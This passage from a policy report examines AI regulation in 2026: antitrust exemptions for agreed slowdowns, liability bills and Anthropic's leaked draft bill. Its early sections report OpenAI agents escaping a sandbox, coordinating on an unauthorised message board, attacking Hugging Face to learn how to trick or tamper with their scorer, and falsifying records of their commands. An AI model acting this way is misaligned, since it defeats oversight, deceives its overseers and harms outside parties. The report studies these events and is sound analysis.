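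OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Amodei later wrote that the incident hurt nobody and caused minimal economic harm.

OpenAI's account includes several admissions that reflect badly on the company. In May, agents in training had started leaving each other messages on an internal service meant only for downloading software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call let the test continue. By then the agents had gained administrator control of the download service, and on 4 July their activity knocked it offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the escape that led to the Hugging Face incident.

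This counts against the theory that the companies invented or staged the danger, since a company planning a publicity campaign would probably leave out the alert that its own staff dismissed. But OpenAI did flatter its models in its first statement, calling the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

### What outsiders established

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two employees of METR, the testing organisation, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

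In a summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they received about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The first agent to post had concluded that it could not solve its task honestly. Within hours, others had found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to detect it and fail them. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some ended their own runs to collect information for the rest. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what a command did, although the cases the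 investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

These findings support a limited claim about danger. Hundreds of agents worked together against the wishes of the company running them and harmed an outsider. However, they were trying to pass a test, and the investigators reported no wider plan to gain power. This report's definition of a rogue agent doesn't require such a plan.

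The investigation had serious limits. Greenblatt explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation from the investigation's scope. The investigators could not run new experiments on the unreleased model behind most of the attack. They relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, and one of those models understated an agent's deception. METR took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of using its models.

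OpenAI could also redact the report. METR says in its opening statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Platformer pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to reveal this much.

The table separates the main claims by the evidence behind them.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, before OpenAI knew of its own role |
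| About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood, using OpenAI's transcripts |
| Most of the attack came from an unreleased model | OpenAI, METR and Redwood |
| The agents reached 41 server programs and took four private collections of code | OpenAI |
| The safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have detected the attack | OpenAI |

The last claim deserves the most caution, because the outside investigators did not examine it and it reassures OpenAI's customers. The first claim is very reliable, because Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and signed Nvidia's letter against restricting such models, so it had no commercial reason to help developers of closed models frighten legislators.

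David Sacks's complaint that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff matters less here than it would in an assessment of Anthropic. If those ties led METR to exaggerate a competitor's failure, OpenAI had the transcripts and a strong motive to correct it. OpenAI agrees in its own account that its agents escaped, communicated and attacked.

Anthropic had similar incidents, which Amodei described as less severe. METR reported that agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and according to The Decoder, it had recorded dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions across all the major AI companies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that by October, AI companies had disclosed that their models had hacked several outside systems, including government websites. The evidence for the less severe cases depends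 more on the companies' own accounts, but these cases make it harder to dismiss the July attack as one company's mistake.

The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the agents were running in the company's own research environment. A rule could therefore have prevented the attack only if it covered what developers do with unreleased models.

### Amodei's botnet forecast and three steps

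*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better than OpenAI's could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). This might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

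Amodei was describing what such agents might become capable of, not predicting that they would do it, so the absence of a botnet by September 2027 would not prove him wrong. The July attack supports part of his forecast, since it showed agents sharing discoveries and recruiting each other. But breaking into one company for a few days is far short of holding computers all over the world while their owners try to remove the intruders. The METR investigation covered one week and did not estimate how quickly agents might close that gap. The time range is therefore the judgement of a well-informed person with a financial interest, which is much weaker evidence than the transcripts.

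He proposed three steps, which developers and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give a team from an outside body, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers.
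2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

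Amodei did not ask for a halt to training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He argued that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

The first step fits the July incident better than a licence does, because the evaluators would see unreleased models. An outsider who learned of the alert on 27 June might have questioned the decision to continue. But evaluators who can only report could not have stopped the test, and even OpenAI's leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

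Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the call to slow down. Agreeing in principle committed them to little, since there were no terms yet to accept. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race. If so, its competitors would also have a commercial reason to want it to slow down.

### Why an agreement to slow down raises antitrust law

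Suppose, using invented figures, that two AI developers share a market equally, and each can spend an extra $2 billion to release its next model six months early. If only one does so, it takes $3 billion in profit from the other and ends up $1 billion ahead. If both do, neither gains customers and each is $2 billion worse off. The table shows how each outcome changes one company's profit compared with both waiting.

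| | The other company waits | The other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This company waits | $0 | −$3 billion |
| This company rushes | +$1 billion | −$2 billion |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If the other waits, rushing earns $1 billion and waiting earns nothing. If the other rushes, rushing loses $2 billion and waiting loses $3 billion. Both therefore rush and lose $2 billion each, although neither would lose anything if both waited. A binding agreement to wait would save each of them that $2 billion.

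The companies save this money whether or not the models are dangerous. If the models are dangerous, the agreement also gives researchers six months to make them safer, but otherwise customers just wait six months longer for a better product. An honest safety agreement and a cartel can therefore look the same from outside. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Safety researchers find coordination attractive for that reason, and antitrust lawyers find it suspicious for the same reason.

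American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition overall. Safety arguments are hard to make under that test. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding by an engineers' association, which had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably prevents agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety.

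A slowdown differs from the barriers to entry that critics usually have in mind. If the leading companies slow down voluntarily, developers outside the agreement, including smaller and Chinese ones, have more time to catch up. The agreement would shut out competitors only if the government imposed its limits on everyone. An antitrust exemption is closer to the kind of capture that weakens regulation, because it would release companies from a law that protects their customers. Under this report's definition, it would be capture only if it also harmed the public, which depends largely on how real the danger is.

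### The exemption proposed by Banks and Schiff

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to permit such agreements. The House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Latta of Ohio offered to the annual defence bill, contained a similar exemption and dates from 18 June, before the disclosure. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill too.

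The senators' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help each other against certain security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. The risks include theft by foreign adversaries, help with biological or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes its developer's control or dangerously improves itself. An agreement to slow down would work as follows:

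1. The companies must intend only to reduce one of these risks. Other purposes may make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they do.
2. Before they start, they must send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and the planned restriction. They don't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period.
3. If someone sues them under antitrust law, they must prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.
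4. The attorney general can ask a court to stop them if they fail to prove this, or if the delay would probably increase the security risks overall.

The burden of proof is a real protection because the companies would have to justify themselves, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the accuser has to show that an agreement broke the law. The attorney general's power could matter too, because an administration worried about China might argue that an American slowdown increased the overall risk by letting China take the lead.

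Other parts of the bill are looser than its sponsors suggest. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. But the bill applies that prohibition only to the section on sharing information, not to the section on agreed delays. A price agreement would still be unlikely to pass the test of purpose. However, developers might agree to withhold a model from a whole class of customers, which can look like a boycott, and defend the agreement as a limit on deployment.

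The bill also orders officials to withhold the notices from the public and to use them only to seek an injunction. A startup or customer harmed by an improper agreement could still sue, but might never learn that the agreement existed.

Latta's version gave officials more power. Notices went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as well as the Justice Department, and companies lost the protection if either agency found that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". It also covered exchanging information and assistance to coordinate delays, whereas the Senate bill expressly covers agreements. Restoring Latta's safeguards and publishing a summary of each notice would make the Senate bill much harder to abuse without preventing an honest slowdown.

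The sponsors' release is mostly about Chinese espionage and does not mention agreed delays. It quotes only one large AI developer in support, Google, whose statement is about sharing threat intelligence and setting standards. The other supporters include trade associations, conservative policy groups and organisations that campaign on AI safety, a coalition much like Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists.

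The evidence that AI companies lobbied for an exemption is clearer than the evidence that they lobbied for licences after 2023. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

### Objections to the exemption

The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" suggests that the exemption would keep competitors out. An agreement that slowed only the leaders would instead help competitors catch up. The phrase would fit better if the companies used joint safety standards to exclude a newcomer, for example by persuading customers to reject any model that did not meet the standards.

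Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests can be consistent, since a company that fears a race might want a law that binds everyone, and permission to cooperate until Congress passes one. But Ferguson's objection exposes a weakness in the case for an exemption, because if the government limited the pace of AI development itself, the companies would not need to negotiate a limit in private.

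In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the demand for an exemption "a ruse" and prefer to structure safety talks another way until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Schnabel and Crane (2026) give the most direct answer in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, where they argue that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. A company's lawyers may cancel a useful meeting over a small risk of a lawsuit, even if a court would eventually have approved it. The senators' release quotes Schnabel endorsing the bill, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

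That argument is a better case for clearer rules than for an exemption. Most of the experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, rejected an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber did not attach names to the quotations, so readers can't tell whether the experts advise any of the companies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, says he thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and describes several ways they can already do so.

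Guidance would suit shared tests and warnings about stolen models better than it would suit a long slowdown, which directly reduces competition. For a slowdown, the companies would have a stronger case if they first submitted a specific plan to the Justice Department and the department refused to clear it.

### Who would control the pace

Karpf accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He points out that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them. He also asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. In his view, evaluators who earn much less will eventually apply to work there, and those who earn as much will depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the energy company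 Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

Amodei's best reply is that he wasn't relying on goodwill alone, since he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers, but this doesn't answer the question about money. Governments could charge developers a fee and choose the evaluators themselves, so a company couldn't dismiss a team that embarrassed it. They could also make evaluators wait a year or two before joining a developer they had examined, similar to the waiting period *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested for regulators in 2023.

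Noah objects that Anthropic and OpenAI should not decide on the solution. This objection applies most strongly to the second step, where the companies would negotiate limits on progress. Their technical knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but less of a reason to let them choose how fast progress should go, because they have a financial stake in the decision and the public bears much of the risk.

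Erickson's complaint about fixed costs is easier to answer. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million. Amodei addressed his plan only to frontier developers, so a startup that builds on someone else's model would not have to house evaluators. The plan could still burden a small company trying to build a frontier model before it had much revenue, unless governments exempted the company or paid for the evaluators.

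Several critics also pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the essay. Karpf said Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Investors might welcome a slowdown that protected Anthropic's position and reduced its spending. But they might be put off by a chief executive who warns that products like his could soon wreck the internet and says the industry should improve them more slowly. The timing therefore gives Anthropic a motive, but it doesn't show that the essay was written for that reason.

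Anthropic's unilateral offer is more informative. It committed to embedded evaluators, who could embarrass it but would cost it little money. Slowing down alone would have been a more convincing sacrifice, but even a sincere company could refuse to make it because, as the table above shows, a company that waits while its competitor rushes does worst.

### Hawley's liability proposal

Erickson also complained that Amodei had not mentioned product liability. Senator Josh Hawley took that approach on 29 September, when he announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Roll Call reports that the bill would also clarify that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or people who use an agent to commit crimes. At Altman's first Senate hearing in 2023, Hawley had already favoured lawsuits over a new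 agency.

AI executives signed the "morally binding" commitment at the White House on the same day as Hawley's announcement. Hawley asked for duties that courts could enforce.

As Erickson argued, liability would not give large companies the advantage that a fixed cost gives them. Liability would also cover an unreleased model that attacked an outsider.

The word "reckless" could limit its effect. An injured company would probably have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. In a case like Hugging Face's, the company's lawyers would cite the 27 June alert and the decision to continue the test, but they might never learn of such an alert if the developer kept it private. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, which would make a developer pay for the harm even without proof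 of recklessness. He also thought that existing consumer-protection and injury law could support some cases, but that claims under hacking laws might fail because those laws often require proof of intent.

Strict liability could frighten small developers more than large ones, since one judgment might bankrupt a startup. It also deters a company only up to the value of its assets. If a botnet caused $200 billion in damage, a developer worth $1 billion could pay at most 0.5% of it. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would then decide which startups could afford to operate. Courts would also act too late for disasters on the scale that Amodei described.

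OpenAI did not say at the time whether it would support Hawley's proposal. Hawley said Altman had declined to attend the hearing. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for disasters, which suggests it would resist a broad right to sue. Anthropic opposed that protection, so Hawley's bill would test whether it also accepts liability for its own agents.

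Another Hawley bill, co-sponsored by Senator Richard Blumenthal, would try to prevent harm by having the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. The bill counts a significant erosion of economic competition as one of those incidents, so the testers would have to consider the AI companies' power as well as their agents' behaviour.

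## Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. The draft was nearly complete, whereas evidence of what a company asks for in private is usually limited to a few letters or an anonymous remark. Anthropic had published a policy framework four months earlier, so readers can compare what it told the public with what it gave to legislators.

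### What Anthropic asked for in public

Amodei made the public case in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had asked only for disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers of AI would take, and a detailed law might well have missed them. He thought the hacking abilities of a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had changed that. He now wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to put frontier models through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

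An aircraft may not fly until its maker has shown that it is safe. The same rule, applied literally to AI, would be licensing. Fortune reported in August that David Sacks had said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei replied that he wanted "rules of the road" with room for open-weight models.

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which came with the essay, was more cautious. It proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months, report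 serious incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator to publish a review of their work.

Anthropic also warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them. It suggested official standards, ratings, a pooled fund to pay evaluators, and random assignment in high-stakes cases. It also wanted the government to explore licensing evaluators.

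Anthropic offered several options for blocking dangerous models. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Congress could require the agency to go to court first to prevent abuse. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal system matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework.

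### The government blocks Anthropic's own models

The Trump administration had issued an executive order in early June on testing the most advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime, and that Sacks had secured this because he feared regulatory capture.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the department cited reports that people could override those safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, and that it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. To be sure it complied, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. According to Axios, it would also have had to apply for individual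 licences.

The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety.

The episode doesn't fit well with the theory that licences protect incumbents. Erickson had argued that if Congress required federal approval for large models, Anthropic would get it and startups would not. But Anthropic was also fighting the Department of War in court over military uses of its models, and despite its size, it lost its best products overnight. A regulator's power to refuse licences benefits an incumbent only if the incumbent can count on the regulator's goodwill. Without that goodwill, the power is a threat, and a large company has more revenue to lose than a startup.

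### The terms of the draft

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Politico had three anonymous sources and a copy of the text, and that Anthropic then confirmed the draft. A spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes the spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

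*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest description of the bill. The 37-page draft does not mention Anthropic and is marked "Last edited 9/29/26". It is unfinished, with an empty findings section and penalty amounts still in brackets.

The draft bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including later fine-tuning, which is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Like the framework, it also has a revenue test of $500 million. The biggest developers would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days.

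The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so the bill covers rogue agents by name. Stopping one would work as follows:

1. An evaluator, whom the developer chooses and pays, finds an imminent risk of this kind. The payment must not depend on the result.
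2. The evaluator reports the risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department petitions a federal court in Washington and makes its own detailed case.
4. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.
5. If the department wins, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

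This reverses the burden of proof used in aviation, because a model stays on the market until the government shows that it is dangerous. These steps don't resemble the "DMV for AI" that Sacks complained of, because a developer doesn't need permission to release a model.

The draft would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in ended 16 days after the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed, so an evaluator who visits every 180 days could easily have missed all of it. Even if the department had known everything about the attack, it would have had to persuade a judge that the incident was about to cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, when by Amodei's account it hurt nobody.

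The bill would stop states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation, and would override much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their laws on subjects such as child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

### The rival bill in the House

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced a stricter bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July after months of negotiation. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte had long sought a Democratic partner for a bill that would override state laws, and Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos had persuaded her to support one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and shows the bill waiting in committee.

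Hashim (2026) compares the two texts in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* and calls Anthropic's much weaker. The table lists the main terms. Its description of the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act comes from PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
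| Who needs an outside judgement of risk | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence, which officials can revoke |
| How often they report | Every 180 days | At least every six months |
| Harm levels | 50 people or $1 billion | 50 people or $1 billion |
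| Who can stop a model in an emergency | A federal court | The Commerce Secretary |
| Who can update the safety standards | Congress | The Commerce Department |
| State laws on frontier safety | Displaced; states also can't suspend models over catastrophic risk | Displaced |

The FRONTIER Act's middle tier covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They must publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. They must also register and pay a fee before they may develop or operate a frontier model. Registration resembles a licence in that respect, but companies have no test to pass and only have to provide names, addresses, owners and contacts. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

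Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license evaluators but only register developers. An applicant for an evaluator's licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will test models. An evaluator can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it leaves the technical standards to the evaluators instead of fixing them in law.

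Licensing evaluators creates a barrier to entry in their market too. Few organisations can test frontier models, and if only two or three held licences, they could charge high prices or keep developers waiting. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by starting the compliance period only after officials have licensed an evaluator that can take on more work.

Two of the complaints about Anthropic's draft also apply to the FRONTIER Act, which sets the same harm levels and lets a developer pay its yearly auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. The FRONTIER Act has a separate problem. Officials may raise its thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them, so if dangerous models become cheaper to train, as Anthropic expects they may, the law will miss some of them.

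### Which companies the thresholds cover

The next table applies the tests to four invented companies, each with constant revenue and spending for three years. For Anthropic's proposal, it uses the June framework, which has the same computing and revenue thresholds as the draft and adds the $1 billion spending test.

| Company | Revenue a year | AI spending a year | Largest training run | Under Anthropic's tests | Under the FRONTIER Act |
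|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $20 million | $200 million | 3 × 10²⁵ | Exempt from the main duties | Not covered |
| Newcomer with rich backers | $10 million | $1.5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | Full duties | Reports on new models and serious incidents |
| Mid-sized developer | $600 million | $700 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | Full duties | Safety plan, registration and yearly audit |
| Leading developer | $50 billion | $40 billion | 10²⁷ | Full duties | All of these and a licensed evaluator |

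The startup is exempt under both bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Sacks worried that safeguards would weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers. A low computing threshold alone would justify that worry, but the revenue test exempts companies of this size. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

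The middle rows are less favorable to Anthropic. Anthropic's plan would require the mid-sized developer to undergo the same outside evaluations as a company with more than 80 times its revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require only a yearly check against the developer's own safety plan. Anthropic's plan would also impose full duties on the newcomer before it had sold much. A suspicious reader could see this as a burden on the companies most likely to challenge Anthropic.

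But the burden is small. If each evaluation cost $2 million, the hypothetical price used earlier for an Illinois audit, two a year would take 0.7% of the mid-sized developer's revenue and 0.3% of the newcomer's AI budget. The draft sets no standards for evaluators, the omission its critics disliked most, and this would lower the price further. A company trying to keep rivals out would have wanted expensive evaluations, or a regulator that could refuse permission.

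EconoTimes reports that social media users also asked whether Anthropic's strategy would disadvantage open-source competitors. The size tests apply equally to open and closed models, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not apply a suspension order to copies people had already downloaded.

### The power to stop a model

Most critics of the draft thought it too weak. Hashim argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would bar any agency or official other than the Commerce Department from suspending such a model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving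 it alone.

An example with invented figures shows why the omission matters. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 billion a year, so a 45-day suspension costs about $1.2 billion. Suppose also that the model may cause a $100 billion disaster if it stays in use, and that the developer can fix the fault during the suspension. The order is then worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above about 1.2%. A judge who had to find the danger "imminent" would probably want a much higher chance, and one who followed the draft's instruction literally would count the $1.2 billion but not the harm the suspension might prevent.

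Calvin's reading is a little harsh, since the whole petition would be about the danger and a judge could hardly ignore it. The imminence requirement is a greater obstacle, because evidence that a model might help someone make a biological weapon seldom shows when that would happen.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI objected that the evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes him as expecting them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic itself has warned about this kind of evaluator shopping. The company had listed several remedies in June, but the draft lacks the standards and licences that would have helped most.

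Nat Purser of AVERI, another group that Hashim quotes, criticised the draft as too rigid. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also displace state laws, anyone who wanted stricter rules would have to get a new law through Congress, which had passed none of the licensing or safety schemes proposed to it in three years.

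Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. These provisions would add real work for Anthropic, so not everything in the draft favours the company.

### A weaker text than the public framework

Whether the draft is an attempt at weakening capture depends on what it is compared with. No federal law required outside evaluations of frontier models, so the draft would have added federal duties. It is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators, emergencies and future changes. The comparison with state laws is mixed. Outside evaluators would judge the risk itself, which is more than Illinois's auditors do, but states could no longer require more than the draft does.

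Anthropic's own framework is the fairest comparison, because the company had chosen those terms itself. The scope of the two documents is nearly the same. On three other points the draft is weaker:

- *Evaluators.* Anthropic had asked for published standards and safeguards against evaluator shopping. The draft has registration and self-certification.
- *Blocking.* Court approval was one option among several in June. In the draft it is the only way to stop a model.
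- *State laws.* Anthropic had opposed displacing them without a federal system at least as strong as its best proposals. The draft displaces them without providing one.

All three changes favour a company that has to obey the law, and Anthropic made them in a document it did not expect the public to read. Its private lobbying clearly did not match its public statements. This mismatch is better documented than OpenAI's in Brussels, where OpenAI had not yet called publicly for strict rules when it asked for lighter ones. Anthropic's lobbying fits weakening capture much better than exclusionary capture, but it was only an attempt, because Congress did not adopt the text and nobody can yet say that it harmed the public.

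Anthropic's motive may have been fear of the government more than a wish to save money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That fear was reasonable after June, because a government that can switch off a company's main product in 90 minutes can use that power to punish a critic. The public also has an interest in preventing this. Anthropic had already suggested court approval in the framework, which came out before the export directive according to HSF Kramer's chronology, so the idea was not a response to the directive.

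But Anthropic had already described a way to meet both concerns. In the framework, it suggested that officials might act at once against an imminent danger, and that their order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A dangerous model would go offline immediately, and a vindictive order would last only days or weeks. The draft instead requires a court decision before officials can act. Fear of abuse can explain why Anthropic wanted judges involved, but not why it dropped the version that would have protected the public sooner.

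### Cimino's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his statement and replies to each part in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few of them. The draft left out some things the company wanted, such as Amodei's September proposals for slowing down, which were too new for legislative language.

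Cimino said Anthropic had always wanted the bill to displace state laws only narrowly and would revise the wording. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that developers can shut their models down. He added that some members of Congress would reject any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere. That is probably true, and the FRONTIER Act displaces many of the same laws. But opposition in Congress is a reason to accept displacement in exchange for a strong bill, and Anthropic had offered it at the start of the bargaining with a weaker one.

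Cimino defended the courts' role by comparing it with the one they play in urgent workplace and chemical safety cases. Mowshowitz objected that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, and that even the workplace law lets officials obtain a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be safer than June's improvised ban. Cimino conceded that the standard must not be so strict that officials never use the power.

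Cimino also said the draft "doesn't replace" export controls or other national security powers. If so, it would not have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Cimino's account is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's report that no other agency could suspend a model. Only clearer drafting could settle which reading a court would adopt.

Cimino pointed out that the draft's harm thresholds came straight from California law. California uses them to define the disasters that a developer must plan for, so a high threshold only shortens the plan. The draft also uses them to determine when the government may intervene, so a model that threatened to kill 40 people would stay in use. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

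### Amodei's later statements

In November, Amodei publicly called for a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The draft covers two of them: risk assessments, and testing and auditing. It leaves out evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors by themselves), and slower frontier AI development overall.

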